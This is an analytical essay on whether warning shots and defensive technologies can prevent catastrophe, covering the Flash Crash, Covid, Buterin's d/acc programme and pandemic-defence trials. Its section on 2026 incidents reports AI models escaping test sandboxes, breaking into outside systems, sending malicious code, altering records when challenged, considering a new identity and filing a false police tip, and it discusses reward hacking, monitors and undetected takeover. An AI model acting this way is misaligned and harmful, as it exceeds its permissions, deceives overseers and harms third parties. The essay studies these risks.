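Narayanan and Kapoor use the Flash Crash as an example in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by almost 1,000 points and regained most of the loss within about half an hour. Circuit breakers for the whole market had existed since 1988, but the fall was slightly too small to trigger them. Five weeks later, regulators approved a rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2013 exchanges began replacing it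 with a system that also blocks trades too far from the recent price.

Regulators approved the first trading pauses more than three months before they published their full account of the Flash Crash. They could do this because a pause limits the damage whatever causes prices to fall. Cutting an AI model off from the internet can likewise work before anyone understands why the model misbehaved. But the Flash Crash was unusually easy to correct. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

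### Covid-19

Covid-19 was a far larger warning, but it changed less than many people expected. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares cited the response to Covid-19 to argue against relying on governments to act after an AI incident. In early 2021 Soares had advised people worried about AI to work on pandemic policy as practice. One goal was a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Soares thought a ban should be far easier to achieve than restraining AI, because governments often fund such research and no large industry depends on it. By 2022 Soares judged that these efforts had achieved "approximately nothing".

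Congress had also dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from a spending bill. One person who replied to Soares thought the funding's supporters had enough influence to get it onto the agenda but not enough to protect it from competing interests.

Others replied with examples of dangers that governments had taken seriously, sometimes before any disaster, such as the Y2K bug, asteroids and poorly guarded Soviet nuclear weapons. One suggested that governments respond better when the harm is sudden and might affect decision-makers personally, and when a response is already available. The 1938 drug law fits this pattern, since the deaths were sudden and Congress already had a bill. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to perform better than they ever have.

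Covid was also an unclear warning about laboratory research, because investigators have never agreed on whether the virus came from a laboratory. Some action came in May 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement. But that August the US health department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, a type that companies had developed very quickly against Covid.

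The prediction of "approximately nothing" was therefore too pessimistic, though the main measures took more than five years and some policies moved in the opposite direction. A similar delay would be much more dangerous with AI if development continues at its recent pace.

### How AI companies responded in 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced that an intruder had entered its systems. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that the attack had come from one of its tests, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing.

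OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' systems. Testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected.

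The review missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found nothing else as severe. One company's warning helped another find its own failures, but a serious incident still went unnoticed for about seven months.

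On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own tests, in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. The television station KRDO reported that the model had sent people messages and files to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. When someone challenged its actions, it altered earlier records and considered continuing under a new identity. The institute no longer provides internet access by default in such tests.

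*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that a convincing warning would show both impressive technical ability and clear misalignment. The summer's incidents showed the ability. Whether they showed misalignment is more open to dispute, because the models were trying to complete hacking exercises and testers had removed the models' usual safeguards. But people worried about takeover have long predicted behaviour like altering records after a challenge.

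Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company changed by the end of August. The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of the riskier training. It also built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. Outside testers must now isolate the models by default and check the isolation before each test.

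Anthropic also tested a possible cause of the incidents. It suspected that models learn to behave recklessly when their training tasks reward cheating, so researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that were vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The result supports the explanation but does not prove that rewarding cheating caused the real incidents, and Anthropic does not think it was the only cause.

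Anthropic had taken some of its most expensive precautions before it discovered any of these incidents. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Companies can evidently act on internal evidence without a public scandal. But in that effort Anthropic overlooked the risks from evaluations, where the break-ins occurred, and reviewers sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

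### The false police tip

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a different group of failures in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had exploited a flaw in outside software, submitted sensitive forms and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said these actions had minimal effects and considered them much less severe than the break-ins.

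The best-known case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions had forbidden creating accounts, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

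Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". They had not noticed the tip until Anthropic contacted them. They then found it marked as spam, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and confirmed that no one had forwarded it to them.

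Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This changed its conduct more broadly than the summer's measures, which had focused on cybersecurity tests. The tip shows that a search for one kind of misconduct can easily miss another, but not that the summer's measures failed, because the model sent it before they existed.

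Outsiders know about most of this only because Anthropic told them. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight group Transluce welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. If a company kept a similar incident secret, its competitors and regulators could not learn from it.

### What governments did and what they said

The US government took its most forceful measure of 2026 before these disclosures. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* describes this as the first time the federal government had shut down a leading AI system already on the market. The dispute was about jailbreaking, or getting around a model's safeguards. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Washington involved far more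 agencies than one would expect for a single technical problem, and that personality clashes and poor communication made the dispute worse. The models were available again by early July.

The shutdown shows that a government can act within days when it has a suitable law and knows about the danger. It is weaker evidence that officials would act wisely, or that they would learn of a dangerous model that a company used only internally.

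After the summer's break-ins, the federal government relied more on cooperation. Companies met White House officials to discuss the voluntary framework Trump had ordered in June for reviewing the most advanced models before release. After Anthropic's October disclosure, the White House told AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

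The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without companies' cooperation. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The investigation could eventually force companies to change their models, but a subpoena only obliges them to provide information.

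Trump made shifting statements about AI without settling on a policy. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence. The task force does not by itself restrict what any company does. In early November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

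Four days after that speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Al Jazeera reported the appeal in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres cannot force governments to meet the deadline.

Some employees went further and resigned. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk afterwards. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. Resigning is more persuasive than making a statement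 because it means giving something up, but it can also leave a company with fewer employees willing to object.

### Which conditions were met

All the incidents below were survivable, so the table covers only the other four conditions for a useful warning.

| Incident | Noticed | Traced to its cause | Led to action | Action came in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Within weeks | Yes | New law by June 1938 | Yes, for thalidomide in the United States |
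| Flash Crash, 2010 | Within minutes | Partly | Trading pauses after five weeks | Probably |
| Covid-19 | Yes, after early doubts | Disease yes, origin no | Partial and slow | Unknown |
| AI break-ins, 2026 | One only after about seven months | Partly | Companies changed their tests; the federal response was mostly voluntary | Unknown |
| False police tip, 2026 | After 72 days | Partly | Internet access suspended within two weeks of discovery | Unknown |

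Detection was the weakest step in the AI incidents, and all the later steps depend on it. Tracing the cause may become harder too. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that several earlier AI warnings had little effect because even experts disagreed about what was happening. Its author reacted strongly to seeing a computer talk, but only after years of thinking about what such an event would mean. On this view, preparation largely determines whether people recognize a warning, much as the stalled bill helped Congress respond in 1938.

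### Acting late but still in time

Yudkowsky doubts that gradual progress will keep defences ahead of dangers. In a July 2025 comment under Daniel Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), he asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis (delusions that chatbots seem to encourage), and why nobody had built one beforehand. He added that even Covid had not led governments to shut down gain-of-function research, let alone invest heavily in defences against the next disaster.

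The basic technology for such a defence arguably existed. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that talking to a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average. Delusions are harder to treat than conspiracy beliefs, but the result was promising enough to make a product an obvious next step. Nobody had one ready, which supports Yudkowsky's point that people do not build defences just because they can.

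However, companies did respond once the harm became visible. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, including those with signs of psychosis or mania. The work came too late for some users, but while the problem was still manageable. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this pattern to be typical, because they think AI's effects will grow gradually enough for institutions to regulate dangerous uses as they appear.

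If they are right, how much delay a society can survive depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose a new harm is killing 100 people a year when officials notice it, and an effective rule takes two years. If the yearly toll doubles every year, it will reach 400 before the rule takes effect. If it doubles every six months, it will reach 1,600. Both would be terrible policy failures, but people could recover from them. The toll would have to double every month to reach 1.7 billion a year in two years.

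Slow institutions can therefore prevent an irrecoverable failure if the harm grows steadily and visibly. Soares's Covid example does not refute this, because governments that respond badly to one pandemic can still prepare for the next. But the calculation does not apply to an AI that causes little visible harm until it is ready to take control. With such an AI, the delay before anyone notices matters most. An AI that had copied itself to outside computers in January could have spent about seven months gaining access to other systems before a search like Anthropic's found the first break-in.

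## Hardening and recovery in the d/acc programme

Defences that are already in place can work even if nobody has noticed an attacker. An air filter removes a virus from a room before anyone knows there is an outbreak, and software without flaws resists an undetected hacker. Most of Vitalik Buterin's d/acc programme consists of building such defences in advance.

### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defence into four domains. Physical defence includes military equipment, but he is more interested in infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster, such as satellite internet and homes with their own solar power. Biological defence protects people from natural and engineered diseases. Cyber defence covers attacks in which reasonable people would agree who the attacker is, such as breaking into a bank account. Information defence covers cases where they might disagree, such as misinformation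 and some scams.

*d/acc: one year later* matches three of these domains to ways an AI might take over the world. It could hack computers, release a terrible disease, or persuade people to trust it or distrust each other. Cyber, biological and information defence would each make one of these routes harder.

It is not always clear which technologies are defensive, a problem Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, discusses in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023). A country's own description is not a reliable test, since many countries have described their nuclear weapons as defensive. Calling a technology offensive whenever its owner can use it to kill people also fails, because a country could cause deaths abroad by withholding a vaccine. Buterin accepts that some cases are unclear. Air filters pose little difficulty because they are hard to use against anyone,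 but an AI that finds software flaws is harder to classify, since attackers and defenders both want one.

### Defence without a central authority

Buterin wants defences that people and local communities can run themselves, partly for political reasons. He argues that free and democratic government does best where defence is easy, and that easy attack tends to lead to constant conflict and then rule by the strongest. His favourite example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped protect it when Nazi forces surrounded it. He contrasts it with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. He would like technology to give the rest of the world the kind of defensive advantage that mountains gave Switzerland.

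A few historical examples cannot establish a general rule, and Buterin mentions a counterexample himself. He wants defence like Switzerland's, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". A castle made defence easy, but it belonged to a lord, who could use it to dominate the people nearby. Easy defence therefore seems to support freedom only when ordinary people share in it, so it matters who controls the defences as well as how strong they are.

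Buterin also thinks a central authority can be the source of the danger. He points out that governments funded the research that may have caused Covid-19, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he adds that a powerful AI could take over a centralized defence, such as a surveillance network for catching terrorists, and use it to attack.

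Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, is an example of what he has in mind. Users write notes that correct a post or add context, and X displays a note if people who usually disagree with each other rate it highly, so no official has to decide what is true. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses a similar ideal called "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

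### Before and after the damage

The table sorts eight technologies that Buterin has recommended into hardening and recovery. He does not sort them this way himself, but the difference matters here because nobody can recover from extinction.

| Technology | Domain | Hardening | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean indoor air | Biological | Removes germs before people breathe them in | Little |
| Vaccines made locally | Biological | Protect people whom an outbreak has not reached | Help a region end an outbreak and reopen, even without imports |
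| Formally verified software | Cyber | Rules out certain flaws before attackers can use them | Little |
| Social recovery wallets | Cyber | Little | Let people regain access to cryptocurrency after losing a key |
| Community Notes | Information | Give readers context before they believe a false claim | Correct people who already believe it |
| Solar power with batteries | Physical | Keeps buildings running if the grid fails | Supplies power while engineers repair the grid |
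| Satellite internet | Physical | Reduces dependence on local cables | Reconnects places that have lost their networks |
| Local food production | Physical | Reduces dependence on distant suppliers | Feeds survivors until trade resumes |

Clean air and formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to behave as specified, are almost entirely forms of hardening. Social recovery wallets, which let contacts chosen in advance help the owner regain access, are almost entirely a form of recovery, and the other five combine hardening and recovery.

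Whether a technology counts as hardening or recovery can also depend on the harm in question. Batteries can keep a hospital powered during an attack on the electricity grid, though they cannot stop the attack itself. They therefore count as hardening when the harm is to patients, and as recovery when it is to the grid.

Recovery could save a great many lives in some disasters. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that most deaths in a serious nuclear war would come from broken supply chains, not from explosions and radiation. If so, a region that could produce its own food, power and medicines would be much safer even if it could not stop any missiles.

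### What hardening changes in the objection

Premise 1, that adaptation corrects failures after they occur, is true of a social recovery wallet but not of an air filter. Most of the technologies in the table involve some hardening, so the objection as critics usually state it does not apply to much of d/acc.

The objection is much stronger against recovery than against hardening, and Buterin has conceded its main point. In his 2023 essay he wrote that extreme climate change, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war would leave some communities intact to rebuild, but that a superintelligent AI that turned against people might leave no survivors, even on Mars. After describing his four domains, he said he had still not dealt with superintelligence.

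He suggested there that people should gradually merge with AI. They would start with tools that keep a person involved at each step, and later connect their brains to computers. This plan would make people part of the superintelligence more than it would defend them against one. Nielsen objects in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that it could increase the danger, because enhanced people would also be better at discovering catastrophic technologies.

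Hardening and recovery can nonetheless work together against extinction. Suppose an attack would kill everyone in an undefended world, but good defences saved 5 per cent of people, or about 400 million. Local food, power and communications might then determine whether the survivors could rebuild. Hardening can therefore help prevent an irrecoverable failure without preventing every death. This argument is less reassuring about a permanent takeover, which could be irrecoverable even with billions of people still alive.

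The dispute therefore moves to premise 4, that defences built in advance would not reliably hold. One possible reason is that nobody pays for them. Buterin acknowledges that avoiding central control makes many ordinary business models harder. In 2024 he complained that many useful biological defences were not happening, even though they would require no coercion and perhaps 5 billion dollars of government money at most. Nielsen similarly points out that the companies that developed Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created.

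In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen explains that markets supply safety when accidents lose companies customers and money, as plane crashes do for airlines. Deaths per airline passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years. Markets do much worse when the harm takes decades to appear or falls on people who never bought the product. A defence against human extinction would benefit everyone, including people who paid nothing for it, so most companies have little reason to build enough of it.

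### Recipes for ruin

Even a society that paid for every known defence might face a threat it could not defend against. In 2019 Nick Bostrom proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless governments become much better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other.

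The technology in Bostrom's version could be expensive and difficult to build. Nielsen considers a more extreme possibility, which he calls a "recipe for ruin". This technology would be cheap and easy to make and could end humanity, or perhaps kill more than 90 per cent of people.

Nobody knows of such a recipe, but Nielsen describes some candidates. One is mirror bacteria, which would be made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria and which immune systems might fail to recognize. Several scientists who had been working towards mirror life have publicly abandoned that work for this reason. Another candidate is a nuclear weapon that almost anyone could build. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, said he knew of a design so simple that he did not want to describe it. Most people still can't try to build one because nuclear material is hard to obtain.

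A technology that killed 90 per cent of humanity would leave about 800 million survivors, so some of Nielsen's recipes for ruin might cause failures that people could recover from. But the recipe would still exist, and if it were cheap to follow, someone could use it again.

Nielsen uses the example of fire to answer the many people who doubt that anything cheap could do so much damage. One person can start a fire for nothing, and it can cause billions of dollars in damage. He cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion, or about five dollars spent on protection for every dollar lost.

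Fire also supports Buterin's case. People changed building materials, installed alarms and wrote fire codes instead of making matches safe, and most now live with a cheap destructive technology without thinking about it much. However, these defences developed over thousands of years, in response to fires that people survived. They still fail regularly, which a society can tolerate only because each fire is limited.

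Nielsen adds that people could improve their defences in many domains and still face disaster because one proved too difficult to defend. If each of Buterin's four domains independently had a 95 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be about 81 per cent. Making one domain's defences perfect would raise this only to about 86 per cent. An attacker who can choose between domains will also look for the weakest.

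There may be dangers that nobody has thought to defend against. Nielsen's example is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. General-purpose defences such as clean air and backup power help against such dangers because people can build them without predicting the exact threat. But they protect only against the broad kinds of harm they were designed for.

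In his 2026 essay, Nielsen treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, although maintaining that threat took a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering has now made world-changing destruction plausible for much smaller groups. He worries that superintelligence would speed up the discovery of such dangers, while many defences would still depend on institutions that change slowly.

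In 2023 Nielsen wrote that d/acc is very sensible if there are no recipes for ruin, but only "a good start" if there are. In that case, he thought, the only workable protection would probably be for people never to learn the recipes. By 2025 he counted d/acc among the efforts worth pursuing, though he said he could not see a complete path to success.

Staying ignorant would be difficult because, as Nielsen himself argues, the same understanding of nature tends to produce both benefits and dangers. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. A society that wanted to avoid a dangerous discovery might have to give up valuable related research and persuade every other society to do the same.

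The vulnerable world hypothesis shows why a good record against known threats is limited evidence about future ones. But nobody knows whether the hypothesis is true, so it does not establish that hardening will fail. Nielsen acknowledges that people's views on it depend heavily on their backgrounds, and that a few examples rarely change those views.

### Armouring sheep and hunting wolves

Buterin's response to a vulnerable world is to make it less vulnerable. In *My response to AI 2027*, he argues that defence should do more to protect possible victims ("armor the sheep") and less to find and stop everyone who might attack them ("hunt down all the wolves").

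Buterin thinks that people who discuss Bostrom's hypothesis often assume the only solution is for one dominant power to watch everybody. Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" that constantly uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. Buterin considers such a system unworkable among rival states, where each would see another's attempt to build it as a threat. A hostile AI might also capture the system if somebody did build it.

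Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, also prefers protecting potential victims to hunting attackers when there is a choice, but he thinks there sometimes isn't one. Societies hunt murderers, for example, because it isn't feasible to give everyone enough body armour to make murder impossible. He wants people to choose between the two approaches case by case.

The comparison with murder shows that hardening is sometimes impractical, but policing murder is a poor guide to preventing an irrecoverable failure. Police usually catch murderers after the killing, which deters others, and society survives the murders that still happen. If a recipe for ruin existed, police would have to stop every attacker beforehand.

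Suppose 1,000 people a year tried to use such a recipe, and the police stopped each one with a probability of 99.9 per cent. The chance of a year with no successful attempt would be only about 37 per cent. If armour also made nine in ten of the remaining attempts fail, the chance would rise to about 90 per cent. Even policing and armour together would not be enough for long, since the chance of getting through ten such years would again be about 37 per cent.

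Some methods of watching for danger also fit Buterin's programme. He supports testing sewage for new pathogens, which requires no surveillance of individuals. Nielsen observes that surveillance has often been important where safety has improved, including in aviation and fire protection, but gives power to whoever conducts it. He is interested in technical ways to limit that power, such as encryption that would let a company screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences without revealing harmless ones. He does not think anyone yet knows how to design such systems well enough in general.

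Kokotajlo thinks defences are not enough against superintelligence. He thinks weaker AI systems might acceptably have bad goals, but the most powerful ones must be trustworthy at all times. Buterin agrees that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. He concludes that capabilities should spread widely enough to prevent this, whereas Kokotajlo wants international coordination to govern the development of the most advanced AI.

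## Defence against engineered pandemics

Buterin's most detailed example of strengthening the world's defences is protection against airborne disease. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a hostile superintelligence kills almost everyone with engineered pathogens. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin gives rough but checkable estimates of how much a few defensive technologies would slow the spread of such diseases.

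### Eighteen times less transmission

A disease's reproduction number is the average number of people one case infects. If the number is 3, one case leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27. If it is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. When nobody is immune or taking precautions, the number is about 3 for the original strain of Covid-19, and epidemiologists usually put it at 12 to 18 for measles.

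Buterin thinks that filters, ventilation and germicidal ultraviolet light could cut transmission by a factor of 4. People who learned immediately that they were infected could quarantine, which would cut it by another factor of 3. Even a crude boost to the airways' immune defences might add a factor of 1.5. The combined reduction would be a factor of 18. Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 and concludes that no existing airborne disease, "even measles", could still spread.

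The claim about measles holds only near the top of that range. Dividing measles' reproduction number by 18 brings it down to between 0.67 and 1, which is just enough to stop sustained spread. Dividing by 10 leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would keep spreading, though more slowly. Buterin adds that his figures are far from the theoretical limits.

The multiplication also assumes that each measure affects all transmission. Suppose better air affects only half of it, because the rest happens in homes, buses and bars without filters. The treated half falls to a quarter of its previous level and the other half is unchanged, which leaves 0.5/4 + 0.5 = 0.625 of the original transmission, a reduction by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. If the other two measures also affect only half of transmission, their factors fall to 1.5 and 1.2, and all three measures together reduce transmission by a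 factor of about 2.9.

| Share of transmission each measure reaches | Combined cut | Disease that starts at 3 | Measles, which starts at 12 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 times | 0.17 | 0.67 to 1.0 |
| 90% | 11 times | 0.27 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| 75% | 6.1 times | 0.49 | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| 50% | 2.9 times | 1.04 | 4.2 to 6.3 |

At half reach, the defences roughly halt a disease like early Covid but don't come close to halting measles. In the simplest epidemic model, a disease with a reproduction number of 3 eventually infects about 94 per cent of people, compared with about 8 per cent at 1.04. At 4.2 the figure is 98 per cent, so a very contagious disease could still infect almost everyone after its transmission was cut by two thirds.

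Measles already spreads through small gaps in protection. If one case would infect 15 people in a population without immunity, more than 93 per cent of people must be immune to stop measles from spreading. The United States declared measles eliminated in 2000, but *From Elimination to Uncertainty* (Morin, 2026) describes nearly a year of continuous transmission there.

The three measures must also work independently. If half of society had all of them and the other half had none, with infections divided equally between the two, transmission would fall by a factor of only 1.9 instead of 2.9. Some such clustering is likely because organizations and countries that can afford good filters can usually afford good tests as well. The measures also overlap. An infected person who stays at home cannot infect colleagues, which leaves fewer infections for the filters at work to prevent.

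### People infected directly

A low reproduction number limits how many people catch a disease from each other, but it does not protect those infected directly by an attack. This limitation matters most if a release happens in many places at once.

If the reproduction number R stays below 1, total cases equal the number of direct infections divided by 1 − R. Suppose an attack infected a million people before anyone noticed. The total would be about two million with R at 0.5 and ten million with R at 0.9. Even perfect quarantine could not bring it below one million, because quarantine would start after those people were infected. Filters already running where people were exposed might reduce the first million, as might stronger immunity.

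Buterin accepts that an all-out biological attack by an AI would be "extremely dangerous" whatever people did, short of uploading their minds into robots. He values partial protection largely because an attack that might fail is less tempting.

### Cleaner air in practice

Filters and ultraviolet light remove or kill viruses very well in laboratories, but in the best recent trials, most of them in care homes, they had a much smaller effect on how often people fell ill.

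Hay, Brierley and colleagues (2026), in *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, randomly assigned 91 English care homes to receive portable filters or continue as usual. Residents with filters in their bedrooms and shared rooms had 0.99 respiratory infections each per winter, against 1.04 for the others. After adjustment, the ratio of the two infection rates was 0.92, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.64 to 1.33. The filters might therefore have prevented a third of infections or none. A fourfold cut in transmission should have lowered the ratio to about 0.25, far outside that range.

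CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes* says in its headline that they can "only if they're used properly". Staff reported that the bedroom filters ran on a median of 97 per cent of days, but the filters were on their quietest setting, which cleaned 60 cubic metres of air an hour. In a bedroom of 15 square metres with a ceiling 2.4 metres high, that is equivalent to about 1.7 air changes an hour. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends aiming for at least five.

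Hay and colleagues doubt that residents would have accepted stronger airflow, because of the noise and the cold. They also suggest that most infections in care homes may spread by touch or at close range, which a filter across the room does little to prevent. They did not measure air quality, so they cannot tell whether the air stayed contaminated or whether people caught infections in other ways.

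Ultraviolet light has produced similar results. For *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (2025), Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues installed 179 devices in the shared areas of four Australian care homes and switched them on and off in six-week periods. The infection rate with the light on was 0.91 times the rate with it off, a difference that could easily be chance. A later analysis of the trend over the whole trial found a statistically significant drop of 12.2 per cent in weekly infections, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. The review *Environmental Disinfection in Long-Term Care Facilities* (2026) describes a study of 81 nursing homes that added ultraviolet light to their air conditioning. Covid cases did not fall significantly, and deaths did not change. Michael Klompas, a Harvard medical researcher quoted in Facilities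 Dive, concluded that the data so far "show a limited impact on preventing infections".

Far-UVC is a shorter wavelength of ultraviolet that appears safe for skin and eyes within regulatory limits, so lamps can shine into a room while people are in it. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) reports 88 per cent fewer infections needing hospital treatment in a Danish care home with lamps in its common rooms than in ten homes without them. A second home also had lamps in the bedrooms, which should have protected residents at least as well, but it had only 31 per cent fewer of these infections, and that difference could have been due to chance. The researchers did not assign the homes at random, each version of the treatment was in a single home, and one of the listed affiliations is the company that makes the lamps.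 Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary.

Two trials may soon provide better evidence on germicidal ultraviolet light. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* describes a French trial with 848 devices in 12 nursing homes. Some devices contain a hidden filter that blocks the ultraviolet light, so neither staff nor residents know which ones work. The trial's last period was due to end in April 2026. A Canadian trial that compared far-UVC lamps with placebo lamps is complete, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*.

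For now, the two randomized trials suggest that devices people will tolerate cut infections by a factor of about 1.1. With 1.1 in place of Buterin's 4, his total reduction falls from a factor of 18 to about 5 at full reach, and from 2.9 to 1.9 at half reach. A disease with a reproduction number of 3 would then die out at full reach, but at half reach the number would fall only to about 1.6, enough to infect more than 60 per cent of people. A factor of 4 is still possible, because far-UVC can disinfect air many times faster than the filters in the English trial, but no randomized trial of people going about their lives has yet shown a cut that large.

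### Learning quickly who is infected

Testing and quarantine cannot cut transmission by two thirds if more than a third of infections occur before a test could detect the disease or between family members who quarantine together.

These defences also depend on people cooperating. In *d/acc: one year later*, Vitalik Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months. About 60 per cent of people put on a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus, and stay at home if they test positive themselves. If those 60 per cent infected nobody and everyone else behaved normally, staying at home would cut transmission by a factor of 2.5. Heavy air filtering already prevents much of the transmission in his story, and masks could provide the rest of the reduction needed.

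Kandel, Oriotis and colleagues tested a modest version of this idea in 20 Toronto nursing homes (*Respiratory Outbreak Mitigation With Point-of-Care Testing in Long-Term Care*, 2026). Half of the homes received machines that identify Covid, flu and another common virus within 35 minutes, whereas laboratory results can take days. The machines did not reduce the number or size of outbreaks (combined ratio 1.12, interval 0.78 to 1.58).

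That comparison is probably biased against the machines. Where the researchers counted tests, homes with a machine tested more than twice as often, so they found cases that other homes would have missed. During outbreaks, their residents were also 11 percentage points less likely to need a transfer to an emergency department. But staff mostly tested people who already had symptoms, whereas Buterin's plan relies on sensors that detect an infection within hours without anyone asking for a test. The trial shows that quick results alone may not stop an outbreak, but it did not test his factor of 3.

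### Detecting a pathogen nobody is looking for

Most medical tests look for a known pathogen. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so it can reveal a virus that nobody thought to test for. Sequencing wastewater can do this before patients see a doctor, which makes it valuable against a disease that spreads unnoticed.

The largest public collection of such data comes from CASPER, an American network. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* describes 1,206 samples that the network's members collected from 27 sites in nine states between December 2023 and December 2025. The sites serve 13 million people, about 4 per cent of the US population. Britain is further behind. UKHSA (2025), the country's health security agency, announced in August that it was starting a programme to develop the technique.

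The network can be very sensitive. SecureBio (2026), a nonprofit that helps run it, reports that CASPER once detected what appeared to be a single measles case among more than a million people, and had detected measles 21 times by March. Nobody yet knows how many cases it missed. The team had also collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs in Boston. It was using AI models to sort suspicious sequences, which cut human reviewers' work by about 80 per cent.

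Speed is a larger problem. In March 2026 CASPER set its own record by alerting a local health department seven days after collecting a sample. SecureBio sees a way to reduce this to five days, and eventually to three with heavy investment. If infections doubled every three days, they would multiply about fivefold in seven days but only double in three. Even three days is much slower than the real-time sequencing in Buterin's argument. Experts would also need longer to interpret a new virus than measles, which they already know is dangerous.

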